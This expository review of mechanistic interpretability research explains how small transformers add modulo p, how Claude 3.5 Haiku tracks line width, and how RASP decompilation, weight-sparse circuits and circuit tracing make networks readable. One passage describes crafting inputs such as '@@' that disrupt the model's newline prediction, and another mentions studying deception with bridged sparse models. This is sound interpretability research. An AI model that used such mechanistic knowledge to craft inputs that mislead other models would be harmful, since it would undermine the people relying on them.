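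According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. They matter for at least some of what a model has learned. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could recognise them individually. But to explain why the model gives a particular answer, the reader would still have to work out what each neuron contributes and how the contributions add up.

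## Reading a geometric representation as an algorithm

A position in latent space can be the value of a variable, and moving it can be a step in a program. A geometric description of a model can therefore also describe an algorithm, contrary to the objection from geometry. Researchers have worked out two such cases in detail. A small transformer adds numbers by rotating points around circles, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, uses a curve to track how full a line of text is.

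### Adding numbers by adding angles

Modular addition works like a clock face with p positions, numbered from 0 to p − 1. A sum that reaches p starts again from 0, so if p is 5, then 3 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for p = 113. The network first memorised those sums and got the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

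The trained network places each number n on a circle, at the angle 2πkn/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. If p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2.

The network stores the coordinates of each point, which are the cosine and sine of its angle. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two identities:

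```
cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y
```

In the example, 3 is the point (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 is (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59, which are the coordinates of 2. The network then scores each possible answer c by taking the dot product of this point with the point for c. The result is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

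| Answer c | a + b − c | Angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 6 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 5 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 288° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 3 | 216° | −0.809 |

With only five positions, the right answer scores well above the others. With 113 positions on one circle, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so a small error could change the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how networks deal with this by doing the same addition on several circles with different frequencies. The right answer has different neighbours at each frequency, so a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than 2.6. According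 to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random initial weights determine which frequencies it ends up using.

The whole method fits in a short program:

```python
from cmath import exp, pi

def add_mod(a, b, p=113, frequencies=(14, 35, 41, 42, 52)):
    def point(n, k):
        return exp(2j * pi * k * n / p)
    def score(c):
        return sum((point(a, k) * point(b, k) / point(c, k)).real
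                   for k in frequencies)
    return max(range(p), key=score)
```

The program represents points as complex numbers. Multiplying two of them adds their angles, dividing subtracts one angle from the other, and `.real` gives the cosine of the angle. The main operations are rotations, but the program has named variables and separable steps like any other.

Both the network's weights and its behaviour provide evidence that it works this way. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted cosines and sines of the sum explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along those directions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the activations along the ten directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. Keeping only those directions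 halved the loss.

A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the loss by about 80%. The remaining 5% of the variance therefore doesn't help with addition, but it is still part of what the network computes. Because the formula is slightly better at addition than the network, it is a very good description of the network but not an exact one.

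Nanda and colleagues also used the description to measure how well the network performed at each stage of training when restricted to the five frequencies. They found that the method had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before accuracy on new sums jumped. The network's answers had not revealed this gradual change. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

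The weights can also be constructed from the formula. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows how to do this for a ReLU network by setting every weight to a cosine with a chosen frequency and a random shift. A single ReLU neuron approximates multiplication poorly, but the errors average out over many neurons. The paper proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This passes Lillicrap and Kording's test of constructing a working network without training, for one very simple task.

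### A different algorithm for the same sums

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network doesn't have to follow the formula literally. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and reports another, the Pizza. The Pizza appeared in a trained transformer whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. If p = 5 and k = 1, the pairs (1, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 2) all add up to 2 modulo 5. Their midpoints are at 72°, 252° and 72°, so they lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Pairs with a different sum lie on a different line. To find the answer, the network has to identify the line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. This requires an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute, because |z| =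 ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

| Numbers added | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer | Pizza score for its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.309 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

Both methods choose the right answer every time, but with the Pizza method, the right answer's lead over the others shrinks when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the method would fail for numbers that are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps here too, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The Pizza network got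 32.8% of sums right with one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

The scores can show which method a network uses even when the answers don't. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in that network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A figure such as 75% is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that Clock-type formulas explain 81% of the variance in pure Pizza scores, and vice versa. A more informative test is whether the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs.

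Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons in hundreds of trained networks and in the original Clock network. In nearly all of the networks with either kind of attention, these inputs formed the disc of midpoints that the Pizza method predicts. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Everyone agrees that the numbers start on circles and that the scores peak at the right sum. The dispute is about the step in between, and it shows that an explanation can fit the data without being the only one that does.

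The wrong coordinates can also hide an algorithm. Earlier researchers found no clear pattern in the frequencies of networks that multiply modulo p. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the order in which they had arranged the numbers. For p = 5, the powers of 2 modulo 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, then repeat. Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Because the cycle has length 4, an exponent of 5 is equivalent to 1, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. If the numbers are arranged by exponent, multiplication becomes another case of adding angles.

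### Deciding when to break a line

In October 2025 Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a geometric algorithm in the large language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper examines how the model continues text whose lines have a limited width. The model has to predict newlines in the right places, although it receives only tokens, without their lengths.

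In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. A programmer might write:

```python
def should_break(count, width, next_word):
    remaining = width - count
    return 1 + len(next_word) > remaining
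```

The model has a counterpart for each of these quantities. To find the one for `count`, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the early activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. A curve that represents a quantity in this way is called a manifold. It is a compromise between placing the counts on a straight line, where 150 distinguishable positions would require either very large activations or very small gaps, and giving each count its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions.

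Attention heads in the first two layers build this curve. In effect, each head in the first layer estimates how many tokens have appeared since the last newline, multiplies that number by the average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The second layer refines the estimate.

The model represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve, stored at the newline tokens. Other attention heads do the equivalent of subtracting the count from the width by rotating one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version, both curves are circles, with the count i at angle iθ and the width w at angle wθ. If a head rotates the count forward by 5θ, the dot product becomes cos((w − i − 5)θ), which is highest when five characters remain. This is the same kind of formula as in modular addition, and it works for any width. In the real model, the cosine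 similarity between corresponding points on the two curves is at most about 0.25 before the head's matrices act on them. Afterwards, it is close to 1 between points a small offset apart.

One head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets, which together distinguish all the distances that matter. Near the end of the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary through the sum of the two separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random position that needed a newline above a random one that didn't 91% of the time.

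The researchers tested the account by changing the activations. Erasing the six dimensions that hold the count worsened the model's predictions mainly where a newline was due. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

They also used the account to look for inputs that would cause the model to make mistakes. Some of the heads that attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 without the insertion. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mainly related to code. This is the strongest evidence for the account,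 because finding the error required knowing how the model does the task, and nobody could have predicted it from `should_break`, which only describes the task.

### One curve or ten features

Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in two ways. The first uses discrete features from a trained dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder. Ten of them respond to the count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three are usually active at once, and their relative strengths show where in the range the count falls. The second treats the count as a position along the curve.

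The two descriptions differ most in length. If ten more features represented the line width, a reader would need up to 100 numbers per attention head to describe how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature. With curves, the reader mainly needs to know how far each head turns one curve relative to the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature-based description a "complexity tax".

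Neither description is exact. Activations rebuilt from the ten features closely match the curve, with slight kinks near each feature. The curve consists of averages, and individual activations scatter around it. A classifier that the researchers trained to read the count from early activations was typically off by five characters. But the features have the advantage that an automatic method can find them. The team had first tried to find the mechanism without features and failed, partly because they didn't know that the model represents the width separately from the count. They could draw the curves only once they knew which quantities to look for.

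Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that autoencoders often split some stretches of a curve too finely and cover others with several redundant features. Someone who inspects one of these features alone might find no meaning in it or misinterpret it. The researchers propose finding curves automatically by grouping features that tend to occur together or to exclude one another. They acknowledge that the word "manifold" is partly a convention and partly a hope, since nobody has shown that real activations satisfy the mathematical definition.

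The choice of description also matters when making targeted changes to a model. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B gradually from one weekday to another. When they followed the curve on which the weekday activations lie, the model's answer passed through the days in between. Moving in a straight line instead made the answer jump between nonadjacent days, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any weekday.

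### Shapes that the computation does not use

Finding a curve doesn't prove that the model calculates with it. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning that circle. For the addition, it uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10, for example, keeps track of the last digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) also describes such circles, and proposes that language models add ordinary numbers with the Clock method.

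The evidence comes from patching, or copying activations from one run of the model into another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. In over 60% of such tests it gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. They also tested month questions that the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, and in 63% of these tests it had the right sum. In those cases the addition worked and the conversion to a month failed, so the description lets us locate the fault. The circle of months appears at the end of the prompt only in later layers, after the addition, and Wurgaft and colleagues steered along it there.

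A model's computation is sometimes simpler than the shape of its representation suggests. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B finds the larger of two numbers. The model represents the numbers along a curve, but changing the activations along a single straight direction was enough to change its answer. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Six neurons then identify or compare numbers within limited ranges, and six more in the next layer combine the results. Hindupur and colleagues write this out as pseudocode but caution that the model may have other ways to do the same task.

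### What is missing for style, judgement and tone

At least for these tasks, then, a geometric representation can be described as code. A source-level description may need angles, curves and rotations among its basic operations, but people can still read it and use it to make predictions. In principle it can be exact, as it is when someone computes a network's weights from the cosine recipe.

All these tasks have a mathematical structure that the researchers knew beforehand. They could change a character count by one without changing anything else, and they knew the right answer for every input. Researchers can't do the same with tact, because nobody can write 150 versions of a letter that differ only in being one step more tactful than the last. People disagree about which of two letters is more tactful, and tact may not be a single quantity. Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions a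 representation of tact needs or what shape to look for.

Even some simple quantities don't produce a clean curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked at three open models and found curves for the nesting depth of brackets and the columns of a table, but not for the rough size of a number mentioned in ordinary text. They suggest that clean curves appear when the model can read the quantity directly from the token, and that quantities that depend on meaning or distant text have a messier geometry. This is tentative, since they studied only four kinds of task and tested what a classifier could read from the activations rather than what the models used. If they are right, tone will probably be one of the harder cases.

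The same limit appears in the line-break study. The curves help explain how the model determines whether "aluminum" fits on the line, but Gurnee and colleagues used only discrete features to explain how the model arrives at that word.

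## Extracting a program from a small transformer

Researchers found the algorithms for modular addition and line breaks by studying the networks at length and writing down what they learned. A more literal test of whether people can describe a network as a program is to try to convert its weights into runnable code automatically. This has worked for some small transformers.

### A language with the operations of a transformer

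Python is an awkward language for describing a transformer because its loops can run for as long as the input requires, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do.

Variables in RASP are sequences with one entry for each input token. The built-in variable `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every entry, work on each position separately, as an MLP does. `select` compares every pair of positions and records which pairs meet a condition, and the result is like an attention pattern. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does.

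Four lines are enough to sort a list of different numbers. This is a slightly simplified version of a program that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) give in *Tracr*:

```
smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
mover      = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
output     = aggregate(mover, tokens)
```

Suppose the input is 30, 10, 20. For each number, line 1 selects all the numbers smaller than it. Line 2 counts them, which gives 2, 0, 1. Each count is the number's position in the sorted output, counting from 0, so 30 goes last because two numbers are smaller. For each place in the output, line 3 selects the number that belongs there, and line 4 copies it, giving 10, 20, 30.

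The counting in line 2 is tricky because attention produces averages, not totals. One solution is to put a marker at the start of the text and spread attention evenly over the marker and the selected tokens. If two tokens are selected, the marker gets a third of the attention, and an MLP can convert 1/3 into 2. The program therefore needs two attention layers with an MLP between them. It also needs every position to see the whole list, whereas a position in a language model sees only what came before it.

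Weiss and colleagues showed that transformers can learn to follow RASP programs. They trained one on a counting task, using both the right answers and the attention patterns their program prescribed, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns similar to the program's. Transformers trained on the answers alone only occasionally found the same solution as the program. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language, but, as with expert systems, this is a limit on what people can write.

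### From a program to weights

Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. It reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable throughout the network. One compiled program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The transformer's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the result. Anyone who knows this layout can read the variables directly from the activations.

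Training doesn't produce such a tidy layout. Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the residual streams of compiled networks into fewer dimensions, without changing the other weights. The letter-counting network worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. The sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The compiler had given `target_pos` a separate dimension for each possible position, but the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number.

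Extracting a program from weights is harder than compiling a program into weights, even when there is a short program to find. Many sets of weights can carry out the same program. A compiler can use a convenient one, but a decompiler has to work with whatever training produced. It also has to identify the variables and where the network stores them.

### Rewriting, pruning and naming

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on one task each and translated them into D-RASP. This variant of RASP divides attention among positions in graded shares, as a real transformer does, whereas the original language only selects a position or leaves it out.

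The procedure begins by rewriting the network without simplifying it. The input to any layer is a sum of contributions from the token, its position and the outputs of earlier layers. The D-RASP program keeps these contributions as separate variables instead of adding them together. For a network with one layer and one attention head, it has 13 lines:

- Four `select` lines compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions.
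- Two `aggregate` lines average the tokens and the positions.
- One line applies the MLP.
- Five lines turn the resulting variables into scores for the next token, and a last line combines the scores.

Multiplying the network's matrices together replaces most of the hidden dimensions with ones a reader can recognise. For example, a matrix in a `select` line becomes a table of how strongly each token attends to every other token. The rewriting is exact if a fixed linear map can replace normalisation, which rescales each vector, but the method fails when no fixed map comes close enough.

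The rewritten program grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, and treating each input to the MLP separately then doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, and the number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables. The program for such a network has 56 lines with one layer and 16,201,616 with four.

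The next stage prunes the program by ablation. Each component gets a gate, and training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the network's. Constants replace the removed components. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, the procedure starts with large groups of lines and expands only the groups that remain after pruning. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduced the programs for the one-layer and four-layer networks to equivalent three-line programs, which average the tokens and choose the one with the largest share.

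Finally, the procedure tries to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with operations from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits, a person has to examine the matrix or run the MLP on sample inputs.

Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs. A prediction matches only if every token is the same.

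### A program for nested brackets

In one task, the network reads brackets nested at most four deep and has to say, after each symbol, which symbols could come next. The recovered program has four lines (with the variables renamed here):

```
shares  = aggregate(everything so far, token)
allowed = f(shares)
scores  = project(allowed)
answer  = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line computes what fraction of the text so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker at the start. The function f determines which symbols are allowed. The third line passes f's results on unchanged, and the fourth turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, so the network can allow several symbols at once.

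No operation in the library matched f, so f is still a small neural network. Huang and colleagues inferred its rule from sample inputs. The rule allows an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share. It allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end of the text if there are equal numbers of each.

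| Text so far | Shares (marker, opening, closing) | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| `(()` | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | opening or closing bracket |
| `()` | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | opening bracket or end |
| `((((` | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | closing bracket |

The marker appears exactly once, so its share falls as the text gets longer. The network can compare the other shares with the marker's to recover the nesting depth from averages, whatever the length of the text.

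For copying a list of distinct tokens, the procedure recovered an induction head without any instruction to look for one. For sorting, it found a different program from the four-line textbook one above. The network finds the smallest number larger than the one it has just written, and stops when no larger number remains. This suits a model that writes its answer one token at a time.

### Which networks had a short program

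Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They were testing a conjecture associated with *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which introduced RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Short RASP programs describe functions that are easy for a transformer to represent. The conjecture is that if a task has a short program of this kind, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones.

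| Type of task | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

For each task, these figures use the network that performed best on longer inputs. The three algorithmic failures were copying text with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers and deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones. The last task takes one line of Python, but the network hadn't learned a general method. Its accuracy was 93.9% at the lengths it had trained on and 63.2% on the longest inputs.

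Normalisation was the obstacle in the five formal languages where a network handled longer inputs but decompilation failed. One of these networks recognised strings without three zeros in a row and was right on every test at every length. This method can therefore fail to extract a short program even from a network that generalises perfectly.

Conversely, a network may use a simple method on short inputs but make mistakes on long ones that are too messy for any short program to match. To test this, the team took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and tried to match them only on the short ones. Three could then be decompiled and three still couldn't, so good performance on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee a readable program either.

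For several tasks, the team also trained ten networks from different random starting weights. On the most-frequent-character task, pruning left seven different wiring diagrams, but all ten networks yielded the same program. The program doesn't specify which head performs the computation, so it captures a similarity that the wiring diagrams obscure. On the task of copying distinct tokens, seven of the ten networks could be decompiled, and seven handled longer inputs. These results are good evidence for the program synthesis hypothesis in small networks trained on one task, but they also show that the outcome can depend on the random starting weights.

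### Building a transformer that turns into code

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) made extraction easier in *Weights to Code* by changing the network. Their Discrete Transformer replaces the residual stream, in which outputs can overlap, with a list of single numbers, and each component adds its result to the end. An attention head can only copy a number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers.

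At the start of training, each component reads a mixture of all the numbers available to it. During training, a temperature setting falls from 10 to 0.1, which gradually forces each component to settle on particular inputs. Once the connections are fixed, an automatic check determines whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, a search program tries formulas until one fits the inputs and outputs (symbolic regression).

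One network learned to decide whether the last two bits in a sequence differ. If we combine two heads that copied the same bit, the extracted code amounts to:

```python
def differ(x, y):
    v = 3.57 * (y - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
    return -0.56 * v + 0.17 * x + 0.17 * y
```

This code runs, but it isn't obvious what it does. Multiplying out the brackets and rounding the numbers gives x + y − 2xy, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A computer can easily do this algebra, and the result is much more readable than the original code.

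The extracted programs got every answer right on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks. On the other four, they scored 99% for binary addition, 98% for matching brackets, 67% for a division task and 2% for a physics task about magnetism. They also closely reproduced five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. The benchmark left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the method would work on an arbitrary task.

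The architecture also affects which program the network learns. The network normally found the larger of two numbers by using an MLP to compute y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues built it without MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. This is useful for anyone who wants a particular kind of program, but it also means that the code isn't evidence of how an ordinary transformer would do the same task. The restrictions also mean that a task that combines information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer.

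### Forcing most weights to zero

OpenAI tried a looser restriction that still allows a model to learn from general text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), it trained transformers to predict Python code, repeatedly setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

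Sparse weights make both the variables and the connections between them readable. A sparse autoencoder can produce features that are rarely active but still affect one another through many weak connections. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online comment about the approach, the main advantage of sparse weights is that they rule out this interference.

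Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks in which the model predicts which of two possible tokens comes next. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They removed a part by fixing its activation at its average value.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works like this:

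```
at every token:     is_quote   = positive for (" and for ('
                    quote_type = positive for (", negative for ('
at the last token:  attend to the token where is_quote is positive
                    copy its quote_type
                    write " if the copy is positive, ' if it is negative
```

The variables `is_quote` and `quote_type` are two neurons in the first MLP. An attention head in layer 10 uses `is_quote` as its key and `quote_type` as its value. Its query is always positive at the last token, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Each node is a neuron or an individual channel that the layers read from and write to.

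The circuit accounts for the task almost completely, but its parts also have other uses. The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them to close strings. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary Python code.

A larger circuit decides whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Unlike the decompiled bracket program, it doesn't correct for length, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model leave out a bracket. Gao and colleagues found this error in the full model and in ordinary dense models of similar ability, whose weights are mostly nonzero.

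At equal predictive accuracy, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, and the team has not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a small fraction of the number in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

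A small circuit can also be misleading. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) largely reproduced the difference in circuit size, then tried the pruning method on a nonsense task. The model had to continue sentences with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the original model had no reason to contain such a circuit. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about ten nodes. In other circuits, some nodes had a different role after pruning than in the full model.

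Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Part of the problem may be that these experiments set removed parts to zero, which gives smaller circuits than setting them to their average. Another problem is that the pruning rewards success at the task, so it can produce an ability the original network lacks. Huang and colleagues make this less likely by rewarding agreement with the original network, including its mistakes. Even so, the extracted program can compute the same outputs in a different way from the network.

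### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to describe when a single weight matters anywhere in a model's usual kind of text, without choosing a task in advance. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python rules describing those places.

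A good rule should cover the places where the weight matters and leave out those where it doesn't. The researchers therefore tested each rule in both directions. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by D, the scores are:

```
recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight on only where the rule holds) / D
inverse  = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight on only where the rule fails) / D
score    = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse
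```

For example, removing one weight from OpenAI's sparse model raised the loss by 0.00042. The rule for this weight was that the current token is `import` or `from`. Restoring the weight only at those tokens undid the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else undid none of it. A rule that held at every token would also get a perfect score but explain nothing, so a rule could apply to at most half of the tokens. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75.

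The researchers then repeated the test on text that hadn't been used to write the rules. The last column below shows how many of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
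| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 12% to 31%, but the stricter test is more informative because many apparent explanations in the dense models passed or failed depending on the sample of text used to test them. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The gap between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any individual percentage.

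Most of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation, even in the sparse models. This may be partly because the rules rarely depended on anything beyond two or three neighbouring tokens. None tracked anything over a longer stretch of text, such as whether a string was still open. A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so it is closer to a comment on when a line of code has an effect than to the line itself.

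The method can show details that a label for a whole neuron leaves out. One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, but some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for single digits and others for numbers with two or three digits.

### What carries over to large models

The tasks in these studies mostly have short programs that people already know, and none requires factual knowledge about the world. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because the model's training data contain so much varied information about grammar and the world. They find it more plausible that a language model contains readable subprograms for particular tasks. Induction heads, which work much like the program recovered for copying, are an example.

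Finding other subprograms this way would be difficult. The same rewriting would turn the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, into a program of more than 10³² lines. The procedure wouldn't need to write out every line, but it would have to discard nearly all of them without losing the behaviour being studied. The procedure also assumes that normalisation is nearly linear and that the model represents positions as GPT-2 does, but most current models represent them differently.

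The Discrete Transformer and weight-sparse models avoid some of these problems by starting with a more readable network, but training a new model helps explain an existing one only if the two work alike. In a preliminary attempt to connect them, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's variable for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

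This suggests that researchers can use a small readable model to identify variables in an ordinary one, at least for simple tasks. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. They also suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, to reduce the computation needed. But they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

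## Tracing one computation in a large language model

Researchers can partly trace how a language model arrives at a particular token, though nobody has decompiled a commercial model. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for this called circuit tracing and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the line-break study. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the findings. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are mostly features and whose arrows show how strongly each node affected the next on one prompt.

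### Building an attribution graph

Circuit tracing begins by replacing the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute, a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features at a time, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph because one feature can replace a series of similar features in successive layers. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

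The substitute is far from perfect. The Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs at once, and the altered model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. (They left out easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident.)

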